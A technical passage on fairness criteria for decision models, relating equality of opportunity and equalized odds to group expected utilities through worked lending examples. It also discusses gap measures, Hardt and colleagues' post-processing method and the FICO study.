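In the examples, the TPR gap of 20 percentage points produces an expected utility gap of 11 × 0.2 = 2.2, which equals 7.8 − 5.6. The FPR gap of 10 points produces an expected utility gap of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

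A gap in rates therefore matters more when the decision has a larger effect on the applicant's utility. With these weights, 10 points of TPR are worth 1.1 to repayers, while 10 points of FPR are worth 0.5 to defaulters. These figures also depend on assumptions that can't be read from the rates. Hertweck and colleagues set a repayer's loss from being refused at only 1 because they assume that she can borrow elsewhere. If no other bank would lend to her and the loss were 10, Δ1 would be 20, and the same 20-point gap would be worth 4 instead of 2.2.

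A utility gap of 2.2 means little by itself, though. If we rescale the weights so that w11 is 1, the gap shrinks to 0.22, but nobody's situation changes.

### Whose claims count

The algebra is the same for repayers and defaulters, so the choice between the two parities has to come from J. In the lending example of Hertweck and colleagues, the applicants' representatives agree that only clients who will repay have a claim to benefit. They therefore compare women who repay with men who repay.

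This involves two separate moral judgments. Choosing J = Y means that repayers and defaulters don't have equal claims, so a difference between them needs no further defense. Group A's repayers average 7.8 and its defaulters −1, and no criterion with J = Y rules out this difference. Restricting the comparison to y = 1 goes further, because it means that defaulters have no claim that counts, even against defaulters in another group.

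A person can accept the weaker judgment and reject the stronger one. They may think that defaulters deserve less than repayers, but that defaulters in group A and group B deserve the same as each other. This view leads to comparing the groups on both outcomes, and so to equalized odds, which Baumann and colleagues treat in Proposition B.5.

The difference matters most when loans do harm. Suppose a lender satisfies equality of opportunity by approving 80% of repayers in both groups, but approves 20% of defaulters in group A and 60% in group B. The lender leaves 480 people in group B with debts they cannot pay, compared with 100 in group A, and defaulters' average utility is −3 in group B and −1 in group A. Even if people who would default have no claim to a loan, they may still have a claim not to be harmed by one. Restricting J to y = 1 ignores that claim and the unequal harm. Baumann and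 colleagues also ask whether it is morally acceptable to ignore the consequences for defaulters.

Restricting J to y = 0 makes the opposite choice. This would be hard to defend in lending because it ignores every applicant who would repay. It makes more sense for COMPAS, where the defendants with Y = 0, who would not reoffend, have the strongest claim not to be detained.

### Other choices of J and the weights

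The same method yields the competing criteria. In each row below, the weights in the formula must be the same for both groups.

| Criterion | J | Whose utility counts | Condition on the weights | Expected utility in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | Y | People with Y = 1 | w11 ≠ w01 | w01 + Δ1 × TPR |
| FPR parity | Y | People with Y = 0 | w10 ≠ w00 | w00 + Δ0 × FPR |
| Demographic parity | None | Everyone | w11 = w10 ≠ w01 = w00 | w01 + Δ1 × selection rate |
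| Predictive parity | D | People with D = 1 | w11 ≠ w10 | w10 + (w11 − w10) × positive predictive value |

Demographic parity, which Baumann and colleagues call statistical parity, has no claim differentiator J, so everyone has an equal claim. It also requires a loan to be worth the same to people who repay it and people who don't. The weights of Hertweck and colleagues violate that condition, so dropping J while keeping those weights gives a different criterion. Suppose a lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Under these weights, the average utility in each group is 7.8 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. But half of group A would repay and only a fifth of group B, so the average over all applicants is 3.4 in group A and 0.76 in group B. Gupta and colleagues compare groups by this overall average, so the difference is unfair on their egalitarian measure, but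 it is not unfair with J = Y, which compares repayers and defaulters separately.

For predictive parity, J is the decision, and the people with equal claims are those who got a loan. Their expected utility depends on w11 − w10, the difference repayment makes to a borrower, which is 15 here. Δ1 and Δ0 instead measure the difference a loan makes to an applicant. Under the same lender, 80% of approved applicants in group A repay and 50% in group B, so borrowers average −5 + 15 × 0.8 = 7 in group A and −5 + 15 × 0.5 = 2.5 in group B. This comparison excludes applicants who would have repaid but were turned away.

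## The conditions on the weights when both parities are required

If defaulters' claims count as well as repayers', the groups are compared twice, once among defaulters and once among repayers. Proposition B.5 of Baumann and colleagues gives conditions on the weights under which the two comparisons together amount to equalized odds.

### The proposition and its proof

Let J = Y, and let both outcomes count. Suppose that all four weights are the same in both groups, that w11 ≠ w01, and that w10 ≠ w00. Then the egalitarian pattern is equivalent to equalized odds.

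Because both outcomes count, the egalitarian pattern consists of two equations, one for repayers and one for defaulters:

w01 + Δ1·TPR_a = w01 + Δ1·TPR_b,

w00 + Δ0·FPR_a = w00 + Δ0·FPR_b.

The proof follows from the results for the separate parities without further algebra. Because Δ1 is not zero, the repayers' equation holds exactly when TPR_a = TPR_b, and because Δ0 is not zero, the defaulters' equation holds exactly when FPR_a = FPR_b. Baumann and colleagues require the conditions of both results.

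The two equations have no terms in common, so a gain for one class can't make up for a loss in the other. The table uses the earlier lending weights (10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default, −1 for refusing a repayer and 0 for refusing a defaulter). Group A has an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 80%, so its repayers average 7.8 and its defaulters average −1.

| Group B (FPR, TPR) | Repayers' average | Defaulters' average | Same as group A for |
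|---|---|---|---|
| (10%, 80%) | 7.8 | −0.5 | Repayers only |
| (20%, 60%) | 5.6 | −1 | Defaulters only |
| (20%, 80%) | 7.8 | −1 | Both |

Base rates don't appear in either equation. Group B could have 200 repayers or 900, and the table would be the same.

Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, also translate equalized odds into two equations that must both hold, one for qualified people and one for unqualified people. But they define "qualified" differently. A person is qualified if some available decision would have a good result for both that person and the decision maker.

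Blandin and Kash also warn that two groups can have the same average but different distributions. A company could give minority and majority employees the same average salary by paying a few senior minority employees a great deal and the junior ones less than their majority counterparts. This can't happen among repayers under Proposition B.5. A repayer's utility is either w11 or w01, so the average determines what share of repayers gets each. If repayers in two groups have the same average utility, they also have the same distribution, and the same is true of defaulters.

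### When a loan makes no difference to one class

Suppose w10 = w00, so that a defaulter is as well off with a loan as without one. This could happen if the use of the money just offset the debt. Then Δ0 is zero, and the defaulters' equation becomes w00 = w00, which is true at any FPR. Only the repayers' equation restricts the lender, and the egalitarian pattern is equivalent to equality of opportunity. For example, a lender could approve 80% of repayers in both groups, but 10% of defaulters in group A and 60% in group B. Within each class, expected utility would be the same for both groups, but equalized odds would fail.

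Suppose w11 = w01, perhaps because every repayer this lender refuses gets an equally good loan elsewhere the same day. The repayers' equation then holds at any TPR, and only FPR parity is still required. If the loan makes no difference to either class, every decision rule satisfies the egalitarian pattern, including one that approves all of group A and refuses all of group B.

Equalized odds still guarantees equal expected utility within each class in all of these cases, but the converse fails. An auditor who finds a gap in error rates can't conclude that either group is worse off without knowing that the decision matters to the people concerned.

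Setting w10 = w00 and restricting J to y = 1 both lead to equality of opportunity, but their justifications differ. Setting w10 = w00 assumes that loans neither help nor harm people who default, a factual claim that evidence about debt collection or damaged credit records could refute. Restricting J to y = 1 assumes that the effect on defaulters doesn't count, however large it is. This is a moral claim, so evidence about the size of the harm can't refute it, though it may make people less willing to accept it.

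Whether defaulters' claims count also makes a formal difference. Suppose that applying for a loan lowers the utility of defaulters in group B by 3 units, whatever the lender decides, but doesn't affect defaulters in group A, and that the loan itself makes no difference to defaulters in either group. If defaulters' claims count, the egalitarian pattern fails under every lending policy. If only repayers' claims count, the loss to group B's defaulters is irrelevant, and the lender can satisfy the pattern by equalizing TPRs.

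A similar problem arises if we compare groups by the share of people whose utility reaches some threshold, as Blandin and Kash mostly do, instead of by average utility. Suppose we calculate this share separately for repayers and defaulters, using the lending weights above. With a threshold of 0, a repayer reaches it only with a loan and a defaulter only without one. The two shares are then the TPR and one minus the FPR, and making them equal across groups gives equalized odds. With a threshold of 5, a repayer still needs a loan to reach it, but a defaulter falls short with either decision. The share of defaulters who reach the threshold is zero in both groups at any FPR, so only equality of opportunity remains. We recover both parities only if the threshold lies between the utilities of approval and refusal for repayers and also for defaulters.

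### When the weights differ between groups

The other condition is that a given decision has the same utility in both groups for people with the same outcome. Suppose that a loan is worth 10 to a repayer in group A and 20 to a repayer in group B, and that a refusal is worth 0 to both. Repayers have equal expected utility if

10 × TPR_a = 20 × TPR_b.

Equal utility therefore requires a TPR of 40% in group B if the TPR in group A is 80%. The lender would have to approve group B's repayers at half the rate of group A's because a loan benefits them twice as much. If it instead approved 80% of repayers in both groups, they would average a utility of 8 in group A and 16 in group B. If it approved more than half of group B's repayers, group A's repayers would have a lower average utility even if it approved all of them.

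Even if a loan adds the same amount in both groups, equal TPRs may not give repayers equal benefit. Suppose refusal and approval are worth 0 and 10 to repayers in group A, but −2 and 8 to repayers in group B. Δ1 is 10 in both groups, yet at equal TPRs group B's repayers are 2 worse off on average. To close the gap, the lender would need a TPR in group B that is 20 percentage points higher than in group A. This is impossible if it already approves 90% of repayers in group A, because it would have to approve 110% in group B.

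The weights may well differ between groups in practice. Baumann and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the same resources don't give everyone the same real options, as a reason to let the weights depend on the group. Gupta and colleagues did this in an experiment on German credit data, assuming that women benefit more than men from a loan they repay. The trade-offs between the lender's utility and fairness followed the same general pattern as when the weights were equal. So a policy can use group-specific weights, but equalizing the resulting utilities will not in general equalize the error rates.

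### Why the conditions are also necessary

Baumann and colleagues show that the conditions are sufficient. They don't show that the conditions are necessary, but we can derive necessity by requiring the equivalence to hold at every possible combination of rates.

The earlier argument for the repayers' weights extends to defaulters. A lender who refuses everyone satisfies equalized odds, and each person gets w01 or w00. A lender who approves everyone also satisfies it, and each person gets w11 or w10. All four weights must therefore be the same in both groups.

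With the weights now the same in both groups, suppose that Δ1 were zero. Take a lender with these rates:

| | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 80% |
| Group B | 20% | 20% |

If Δ1 is zero, repayers all have the same utility whatever the lender does, and defaulters have equal expected utility because the FPRs match. The egalitarian pattern then holds but equalized odds fails, so Δ1 can't be zero. If we change group B's rates to 80% and 80%, the TPRs match and the FPRs don't, and the same argument shows that Δ0 can't be zero.

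The derivation assumes little about what the lender can do. Any lender can approve every application or refuse every application. The lender can reach the rates in the table by using an informative score for group A and approving a random 20% of group B. If the lender had no information about any applicant, it could not tell repayers from defaulters, so the TPR and the FPR would be equal within each group. Either parity would then imply the other, and it would be enough for the loan to matter to one class.

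A particular lender can still satisfy both requirements by coincidence when the weights differ. Suppose refusal and approval are worth 0 and 10 to repayers in group A, and −8 and 12 to repayers in group B. If the lender approves 80% of repayers in both groups, their average utility is 8 in each group, since 10 × 0.8 = 8 and −8 + 20 × 0.8 = 8. If the lender instead approves 70% in both groups, the TPRs are still equal, but the average utility is 7 in group A and 6 in group B.

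### Changes to the weights that don't matter

Shifting or rescaling all four weights together changes nothing. When we compare repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters, we can also add one constant to both of the repayers' weights and a different one to both of the defaulters' weights. For example, adding 100 to w11 and w01 changes them from 10 and −1 to 110 and 99. The effect of a loan on a repayer is still 11, and the extra 100 cancels from the two sides of the equation. We can also multiply each class's weights by its own nonzero factor.

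This means nobody has to decide how a repayer's loss compares with a defaulter's. Two people might disagree about whether it is worse to miss a loan you could have repaid or to fall into debt with one you couldn't. They could still agree that equalized odds is the right test, provided they both accept J = Y and think the loan matters to each class. To compare groups by a single overall average, they would have to settle the disagreement.

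The signs of Δ1 and Δ0 don't matter either, just as the sign of Δ0 didn't matter for FPR parity. The criterion is the same whether a false positive is a benefit or a harm. If D = 1 were a decision to detain a defendant, for example, both effects would probably be negative.

For equal rates to mean equal utilities, a positive decision only has to have a nonzero effect on utility within each outcome class. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, describe fairness metrics based on the confusion matrix as implicitly assuming more than this, namely that a positive decision has the same benefit or harm for people with either outcome. They show that the TPR and the FPR are expected utilities if approval is worth 1 to everyone and refusal is worth 0, but those weights are only necessary for the rate and the average utility to be the same number. They also consider a treatment worth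 1 to patients who have a disease and −1 to those who don't, with no treatment worth 0 to either. These weights satisfy the conditions of Proposition B.5, even though the two effects have opposite signs.

The size of the weights matters once parity is only approximate. In *When fairness metrics fail*, Fadina and Schmidt (2024) prove that if two groups differ even slightly in their shares of approved repayers or refused defaulters, weights can be chosen to make the gap in average utility as large as you like. These weights can be absurdly large, and they accept that real utilities have limits. Still, an auditor needs to know how much the decision matters to judge a small departure from equalized odds, though not to recognize exact equalized odds.

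### Why one overall average is not enough

It might seem simpler to require that the groups have the same expected utility overall. A group's overall average is

E(U ∣ A = a) = p_a × (w01 + Δ1·TPR_a) + (1 − p_a) × (w00 + Δ0·FPR_a).

The bracketed expressions are the averages for repayers and defaulters, and the base rate determines how much each contributes. Equalized odds requires each bracket to be the same in both groups, while equal overall utility only requires the totals to match.

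The totals can match even when both parities fail. Suppose half of each group would repay, a loan is worth 10 to everyone who gets one, and a refusal is worth 0.

| | TPR | FPR | Repayers' average | Defaulters' average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Group B | 70% | 30% | 7 | 3 | 5 |

With these weights, comparing overall averages is the same as comparing selection rates. The lender approves half of each group, so the overall averages are equal. But in group B, repayers do worse than in group A, and defaulters do better by the same amount.

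The offsetting can look worse when loans harm defaulters. Suppose the base rates are still 50% and the earlier lending weights apply, so a loan adds 11 units of utility for a repayer and takes 5 from a defaulter. The lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group A, and 90% of repayers and 42% of defaulters in group B. With 1,000 applicants in each group, 50 more repayers get a loan in group B than in group A, which adds 550 units, and 110 more defaulters end up in debt, which removes 550. The overall average is 3.4 in both groups because the harm to the additional defaulters cancels the gain to the additional repayers.

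Choosing other weights can't solve this problem. Suppose that equalized odds holds and the overall averages match, with neither rate at 0% or 100%. The lender can change group B's TPR slightly, then change its FPR by just enough to restore the group's average, and equalized odds fails. If one of the rates has no effect on the average, the lender can change that rate alone. A single equation leaves this freedom whatever the weights are, and equalized odds removes it by adding another equation.

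With group-specific weights, an overall average can reproduce one of the parities. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B would repay. If an approved repayer has a weight of 2 in group A and 5 in group B, and everyone else has a weight of 0, each group's overall average equals its TPR, because 0.5 × 2 and 0.2 × 5 both equal 1. This reproduces equality of opportunity, but no choice of weights reproduces equalized odds. Wilms and Heitz prove a general result about the best available trade-offs between a decision maker's utility and fairness, where fairness is measured by a single score built from one expected utility per group. They note that this result doesn't cover equalized odds either, which needs two such scores.

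Overall averages can also differ when equalized odds holds, as they did earlier with the lending weights. A second example uses the weights w11 = 0, w01 = w00 = −0.4 and w10 = −0.8, from a medical example by Baumann and colleagues. Suppose the two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the decision maker approves 80% of people with Y = 1 and 20% of people with Y = 0 in each group.

| | People with Y = 1 | People with Y = 0 | Overall average |
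|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 50% | −0.08 | −0.48 | −0.28 |
| Base rate 20% | −0.08 | −0.48 | −0.40 |

The second group's overall average is lower because it has more people with Y = 0, who fare worse. Whenever equalized odds holds, and the weights are the same in both groups, the gap between the overall averages is

(p_a − p_b) × (average for Y = 1 − average for Y = 0),

which here is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or the two outcome classes happen to have the same average utility.

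Fadina and Schmidt compare groups by overall average utility. They prove that there is no disadvantage if equalized odds holds, base rates are equal, and an approved defaulter has the same utility as a refused repayer. The last condition is unnecessary, because if two groups have the same base rate, TPR and FPR, each cell of the confusion table contains the same share of both groups, and any common set of weights gives them the same average utility. Fadina and Schmidt expect equal base rates to be rare, so they doubt that the result will often apply.

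Making selection rates equal as well doesn't guarantee equal average benefit. Suppose the lender decides each application by a coin toss in the original groups, where 50% and 20% would repay. Selection rates are equal and equalized odds holds. With the lending weights, the average benefit is 4.5 for repayers and −2.5 for defaulters in both groups, so the overall average is 1 in group A and −1.1 in group B.

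Equalizing the overall averages may require different decisions. In Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example, a bank approves 80% of applicants in each group. Of the approved applicants, 95% repay in the standard group and 90% in the protected group. A repaid mortgage is worth 310,000, a default 160,000 and a refusal 190,000, so the average is 280,000 for the standard group and 274,000 for the protected group. They conclude that the bank should lower the protected group's approval rate to 60%. This is a mistake, because they still count 72% of the group as approved applicants who repay, even though the bank would approve only 60% of the group. If 90% of approved applicants still repay, the lower approval rate reduces the group's average to 253,000. To reach 280,000, the bank would have to raise the approval rate to about 86%.

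Sometimes no approval rate for the protected group is high enough to equalize average utility. In another of their examples, a college admits 80% of applicants from each group, and 90% of admitted students in the standard group finish their degrees, compared with 70% in the protected group. Equalized odds doesn't require equal completion rates. A completed degree is worth 170,000 and every other result is worth 0, so the gap in average utility is 27,200. If the college admitted every applicant from the protected group and 70% of them still finished, the gap would be 3,400. To remove it, the college would have to help more of these students finish or admit fewer people from the standard group.

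## Measuring and correcting departures from equalized odds

Baumann and colleagues show when exact equality of true positive and false positive rates across groups amounts to equal expected benefit. Real decisions almost never reach exact equality, and even a lender who treated both groups alike would show some gap in a finite sample, so an auditor needs to measure how far a lender is from equalized odds. The auditor has two gaps to report, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, and a lender can shrink one while widening the other. Ranking lenders or training a model towards equalized odds requires combining the gaps into one number, and no way of doing so is obviously best.

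### Four ways to combine the gaps

The simplest measure is the larger of the two gaps. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) uses it for yes-or-no decisions. Limiting the larger gap also limits the smaller one, but the measure otherwise ignores the smaller gap. The mean of the two absolute gaps counts both equally.

A weighted sum takes account of how much the decision matters to each class. It is

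∣Δ1∣ × ∣TPR_a − TPR_b∣ + ∣Δ0∣ × ∣FPR_a − FPR_b∣,

which with the earlier lending weights is 11 times the TPR gap plus 5 times the FPR gap.

Xu uses conditional mutual information (CMI), written I(D; A ∣ Y). It measures how much knowing an applicant's group reduces uncertainty about the decision when the outcome is already known. Uncertainty is in bits, where a 50% chance of approval is one bit and a certain decision is zero. For repayers, the reduction is the uncertainty of their decisions overall minus the average uncertainty within each group, weighted by group size. The same calculation applies to defaulters, and the CMI is the average of the two results, weighted by the number of people in each class. It is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

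In the table, group A is always at (20%, 80%). As before, group A has 500 repayers and 500 defaulters, and group B has 200 repayers and 800 defaulters.

| Group B (FPR, TPR) | Larger gap | Mean gap | Weighted sum | CMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50%, 80%) | 30 points | 15 points | 1.5 | 0.044 bits |
| (20%, 60%) | 20 points | 10 points | 2.2 | 0.010 bits |
| (2%, 62%) | 18 points | 18 points | 2.9 | 0.053 bits |

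The lender who puts group B at (2%, 62%) has the smallest departure from equalized odds when measured by the larger of the two gaps, but the largest by every other measure. The weighted sum is lowest for the lender who approves half of group B's defaulters, because under these weights a loan affects a defaulter less than it affects a repayer.

To use the weighted sum, people have to agree on how a repayer's loss compares with a defaulter's, which they don't need to do when checking only whether equalized odds holds exactly. They also have to choose between averages and totals. At (50%, 80%), 240 more of group B's defaulters get loans than would at group A's rate, and at 5 units each the total harm is 1,200. At (20%, 60%), 40 fewer repayers get loans, and at 11 units each the total harm is 440. The total harm is greater at (50%, 80%), even though the average harm per person is greater at (20%,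 60%).

The CMI is convenient when there are many classes and groups. Xu applies it to a task with 20 occupations and nine groups, where equalized odds would require 3,040 equations. But the CMI depends on group sizes. If group B had 100 applicants instead of 1,000, with the same base rate and the same treatment, the CMI for (50%, 80%) would fall from 0.044 to 0.020 bits. The other three measures would not change. A lender can therefore have a low CMI partly because the group it treats differently is small.

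Sampling error also tends to make estimates of the CMI too high, as Xu shows. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome and decision, the excess is about 1.44/n bits in a sample of n people. With 100 applicants, that is 0.014 bits, more than the departure at (20%, 60%). Absolute gaps have a similar bias, because when the true gap is zero, chance can only push the estimate above zero.

### Gaps that cancel

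Pérez-Peralta and colleagues say that they measure separation by averaging the absolute gaps in false positive and false negative rates. The formula they print is

½ × ∣(FPR_a − FPR_b) + (FNR_a − FNR_b)∣,

where FNR is the false negative rate, or one minus the TPR. This formula takes the absolute value after adding the gaps, so gaps in opposite directions cancel.

Suppose group A has an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, and group B has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30%. The differences (A minus B) are +20 and −20 points, so the formula gives zero. The mean of the absolute differences is 20 points.

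The lender approves 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group A, compared with 70% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group B. Both rates are 20 points higher for group A, so she is more lenient towards that group, yet she gets a perfect score under the formula.

The cancellation is systematic because the FNR gap is the TPR gap with its sign reversed, which makes the formula half the difference between the groups in TPR − FPR. TPR − FPR measures how well the decisions distinguish repayers from defaulters, and it can be the same in two groups even if one of them gets loans much more easily. The formula therefore usually understates the departure when a lender uses a lower threshold for one group. For example, if both groups had the four-score table from the lending example, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1 would give them (FPR, TPR) pairs of (20%, 80%) and (62%, 98%). The formula gives 12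 points, while the mean of the absolute gaps is 30.

Replacing the FNR with the TPR would not help, because the gaps would then cancel when one group had more errors of both kinds. The solution is to take each absolute value before adding:

½ × (∣FPR_a − FPR_b∣ + ∣FNR_a − FNR_b∣).

This matches the description Pérez-Peralta and colleagues give in words. But if their experiments used the printed formula, some of their models could be further from equalized odds than the reported scores indicate.

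### How much a small gap can hide

An auditor who measures the gaps correctly might accept any gap below some tolerance ε, which researchers call ε-fairness. But Fadina and Schmidt prove that any nonzero gap can coexist with an arbitrarily large difference in average utility if the stakes are high enough (see the previous section).

They also bound the gap in average utility between groups when the stakes are limited. The bound uses three shares of each group's members: approved repayers, refused defaulters, and everyone approved. If each share differs between the groups by at most ε, and each relevant difference between utility weights is at most K, then one group's average utility can fall short of the other's by at most 3εK.

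In the college example, a completed degree is worth 170,000 and dropping out now leaves a student with a debt of 60,000, so K is 230,000. A tolerance of one percentage point then guarantees only that the gap in average utility is at most 6,900. The debt also makes a given gap in probabilities more serious. At equal admission rates, it raises the gap in average utility from 27,200, when dropping out cost nothing, to 36,800.

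The problem remains even though equalized odds compares repayers only with repayers, because the gap in their average utility is the TPR gap multiplied by the size of Δ1.

### Correcting the decisions of a finished model

Suppose an audit finds group A at (20%, 80%) and group B at (10%, 60%). Hardt and colleagues proposed correcting this by post-processing, which doesn't require retraining the model. The lender changes some of the model's decisions at random, with a probability that depends on the decision and the applicant's group.

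For each group, the lender chooses two probabilities. Let α be the chance of approving someone the model approved, and β the chance of approving someone it refused. The group's new rates are

new TPR = α × TPR + β × (1 − TPR),

new FPR = α × FPR + β × (1 − FPR).

If α is 1 and β is 0, the lender keeps every decision, and the group's point stays where it was. If both are 0, she refuses everyone, and if both are 1, she approves everyone. If α is 0 and β is 1, she reverses every decision, which would move group A to (80%, 20%). All other choices are mixtures of these four, so the points a group can reach form a four-sided region with the four resulting points as its corners. Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender who uses only the decision and the group can reach exactly the points in this region.

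Equalized odds requires one point for both groups, so it must lie in both regions. The lender wants a high TPR and a low FPR, so she looks along the upper edges. Group A's edge runs from (0%, 0%) to (20%, 80%), so at an FPR of x% its height is 4x. Group B's edge runs from (10%, 60%) to (100%, 100%), where its height is 60 + (4/9)(x − 10). The edges cross where

4x = 60 + (4/9)(x − 10),

which gives x = 15.625 and a height of 62.5. The crossing point is (15.625%, 62.5%).

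To choose among all the points that both groups can reach, the lender sets a cost for each kind of mistake and minimizes the expected cost. The four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy

0.8α_A + 0.2β_A = 0.6α_B + 0.4β_B,

0.2α_A + 0.8β_A = 0.1α_B + 0.9β_B,

where the first line equalizes the TPRs and the second equalizes the FPRs. The expected cost is also linear in these probabilities, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. All the coefficients come from the confusion tables.

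If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the solution is the crossing point. For group A, α is 0.78125 and β is 0, so the lender randomly refuses 21.875% of the people the model would approve. For group B, α is 1 and β is 0.0625, so she randomly approves 6.25% of the people the model would refuse.

| Average number approved | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, repayers (of 500) | 400 | 312.5 |
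| Group A, defaulters (of 500) | 100 | 78.1 |
| Group B, repayers (of 200) | 120 | 125 |
| Group B, defaulters (of 800) | 80 | 125 |

The number of mistakes rises from 360 to about 466 among 2,000 applicants. Most of the change comes from refusing creditworthy people in group A. Group B's repayers get only five more loans, while its defaulters get 45 more. Under the lending weights, total utility falls by 853 in group A and by 170 in group B, the kind of result that motivates the levelling-down objection.

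The linear program's best solution can also be useless, because it is to refuse everyone when a default costs the lender more than about 2.15 times what she earns on a repaid loan.

### Correcting a score, and the FICO study

The lender can do better if she post-processes a score instead of a yes-or-no decision. The 500 people in group A whom the model approved include 200 with a score of 0.95 and 300 with a score of 0.70, and the correction above refuses people at random from both. With the scores, she could approve everyone at 0.95 and hold a lottery only among those at 0.70. If she still had only yes-or-no decisions for group B, the best rates the two groups could share would be a false positive rate of about 11.8% and a true positive rate of about 60.8%. She would approve 54% of group A's applicants at 0.70 and 2% of the group B applicants the model refused, and make about 427 mistakes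 instead of 466.

This is an example of Hardt and colleagues' general method, which gives each group two thresholds. The lender approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability. By choosing the thresholds and the probability, she can put a group anywhere between its ROC curve and the diagonal. The best points available under equalized odds therefore lie on whichever group's curve is lowest at each FPR. If the curves are continuous, equality of opportunity needs only one threshold per group and no randomization.

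Hardt and colleagues used this method in their FICO study, where equalized odds left the lender with 80.2% of the maximum profit. They compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. Among those who would not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under a single cutoff for everyone.

Holding every group to the accuracy of the hardest one to predict makes decisions worse for everyone else, however few people are in that group, so the loss does not shrink in proportion to the group's size. Hardt and colleagues see this as a strong incentive to predict well for small groups.

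The 80.2% comes from old scores and an assumed cost ratio, so it does not estimate what a lender would lose today. Hardt and colleagues also counted default on any account instead of default on the new loan, partly because the higher default rate made the difference between equalized odds and equality of opportunity easier to see.

### When post-processing is the wrong tool

If the score is the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows about the applicant, including the group, then post-processing gives the best decisions possible under equalized odds. Real scores fall short of this ideal, and Hardt and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let d be the largest difference, across all cutoffs, between the share of people above the cutoff on the lender's score and the share above it on the ideal score, measured separately for each group and outcome. If no mistake causes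 a loss greater than 1, the extra loss is at most 2√2 × d per applicant. This bound is loose, since a difference of five percentage points allows an extra loss of 0.14.

Retraining can do much better than post-processing. Suppose the lender could have trained a different model with an FPR of 15% and a TPR of 75% for both groups. It would make 370 mistakes, ten more than the original model, so a lender who trained only for accuracy would reject it. But it already satisfies equalized odds, while post-processing the original model to satisfy equalized odds leads to 466 mistakes. Post-processing can't match the second model because, at an FPR of 15%, the highest TPR it can reach for group B is about 62%.

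Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when investing in better features and more data is no longer possible. They also warn that post-processing can be near-optimal under the equalized odds constraint and still produce poor decisions, or decisions far worse than the original ones.

Whether the correction looks fair may depend on facts missing from the lender's counts. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases. In the first, the most accurate score adds points for belonging to the group that repays more often, and the correction removes those points. In the second, the score is the applicant's wealth, which predicts repayment equally well for everyone but is higher in one group. Here the correction introduces group-based treatment by subtracting points from members of the wealthier group. The joint statistics of outcomes, groups and scores are identical in both cases, so no test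 based on them can tell the cases apart.

### Lotteries and similar applicants

Because the correction is randomized, two group A applicants in the worked case could have identical files, yet one could get a loan and the other be refused. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, argue that using two thresholds with a fixed probability between them violates individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly.

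They illustrate this with credit scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In their two-group example, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant at 25 is 6.6 times more likely to default. A white applicant at 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times more likely to default than the one at 25. So differences in applicants' chances of a loan under this rule don't match differences in their risk of default.

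Black applicants between their two thresholds have a 97.2% chance of approval. No white applicant between thresholds can get that chance, and no Black applicant has a 50% chance. Small and colleagues regard this as a further kind of unfairness. They propose a criterion, equalized individual odds, which requires that any chance of approval available in one group also be available at some score in every other group.

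They replace the flat probability with a curve that rises smoothly from the lower threshold to the upper one, choosing thresholds and curves that keep the groups' error rates nearly equal. The white applicant at 49.5 is then between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one at 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy changes by at most 0.016 percentage points in the groups they report, so the jumps were unnecessary on these data.

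Small and colleagues found the same problem in COMPAS. With fixed randomization, white men with rescaled scores from 24 to 41 all had an 11.6% chance of a high-risk label, although those at the top of the range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom.

Decisions based on smooth curves are still random, so two people with the same score can get different decisions. The solution also leaves out Hispanic applicants in the credit study. Their ROC curve was the lowest at the chosen point, so they keep a single cutoff at 30, with certain rejection below it and certain approval above it. Applicants in the other groups can have approval probabilities between 0 and 1, but no Hispanic applicant can, so the results do not satisfy equalized individual odds across all four groups.

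### The price of getting closer

A lender that would lose too much accuracy under exact equalized odds may want to know how much it would lose with each step towards it. Xu gives a frontier that shows the most informative decisions possible at each level of violation. Xu measures violation with the CMI, and informativeness with the mutual information between the decision and the true outcome.

The frontier must be concave because the lender can choose between models at random. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide which of two models to use for each applicant, and records the choice. The informativeness and violation of this combined model are then averages of the two models' values. By varying the coin's bias, she can reach every point on the straight line between the two models, so the frontier can't dip below that line. As she approaches exact equalized odds, the informativeness lost by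 removing each further unit of violation therefore never falls, and it may rise steeply.

On a standard set of bank data, Xu found that models could remove much of the violation while losing little information, but that the loss rose steeply as they removed the last part. Accepting a very small violation recovered nearly all of the lost information. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the stakes, for the reason Fadina and Schmidt give, and the CMI needs to be very small to give a strong guarantee. Xu proves that the average covariance between suitably scaled tests of the decision and of the group, within outcome classes, is at most the square root of twice the CMI, measured in natural units. A CMI of 0.01 still allows a covariance of up to 0.14.

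Equalized odds need not reduce accuracy, since perfect predictions satisfy it. Xu proves that there is a trade-off if the applicant's other features are unrelated to the group once the outcome is known, every outcome can occur in every group, and knowing the group improves prediction. Under these conditions, the most informative decisions that satisfy equalized odds are the best ones that ignore the group. The condition on the features is strong because it means that any rule that ignores the group satisfies equalized odds. Xu accepts that raw data may not meet this condition.

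Xu's method adds the CMI as a penalty during training, so it changes the model's scores as well as its decisions. In experiments on photographs and census occupations, several competing methods looked good only after their scores were turned into decisions, and the scores themselves still depended on the group. A lender who corrects only the final decisions may find that the gap returns when she moves the cutoff.

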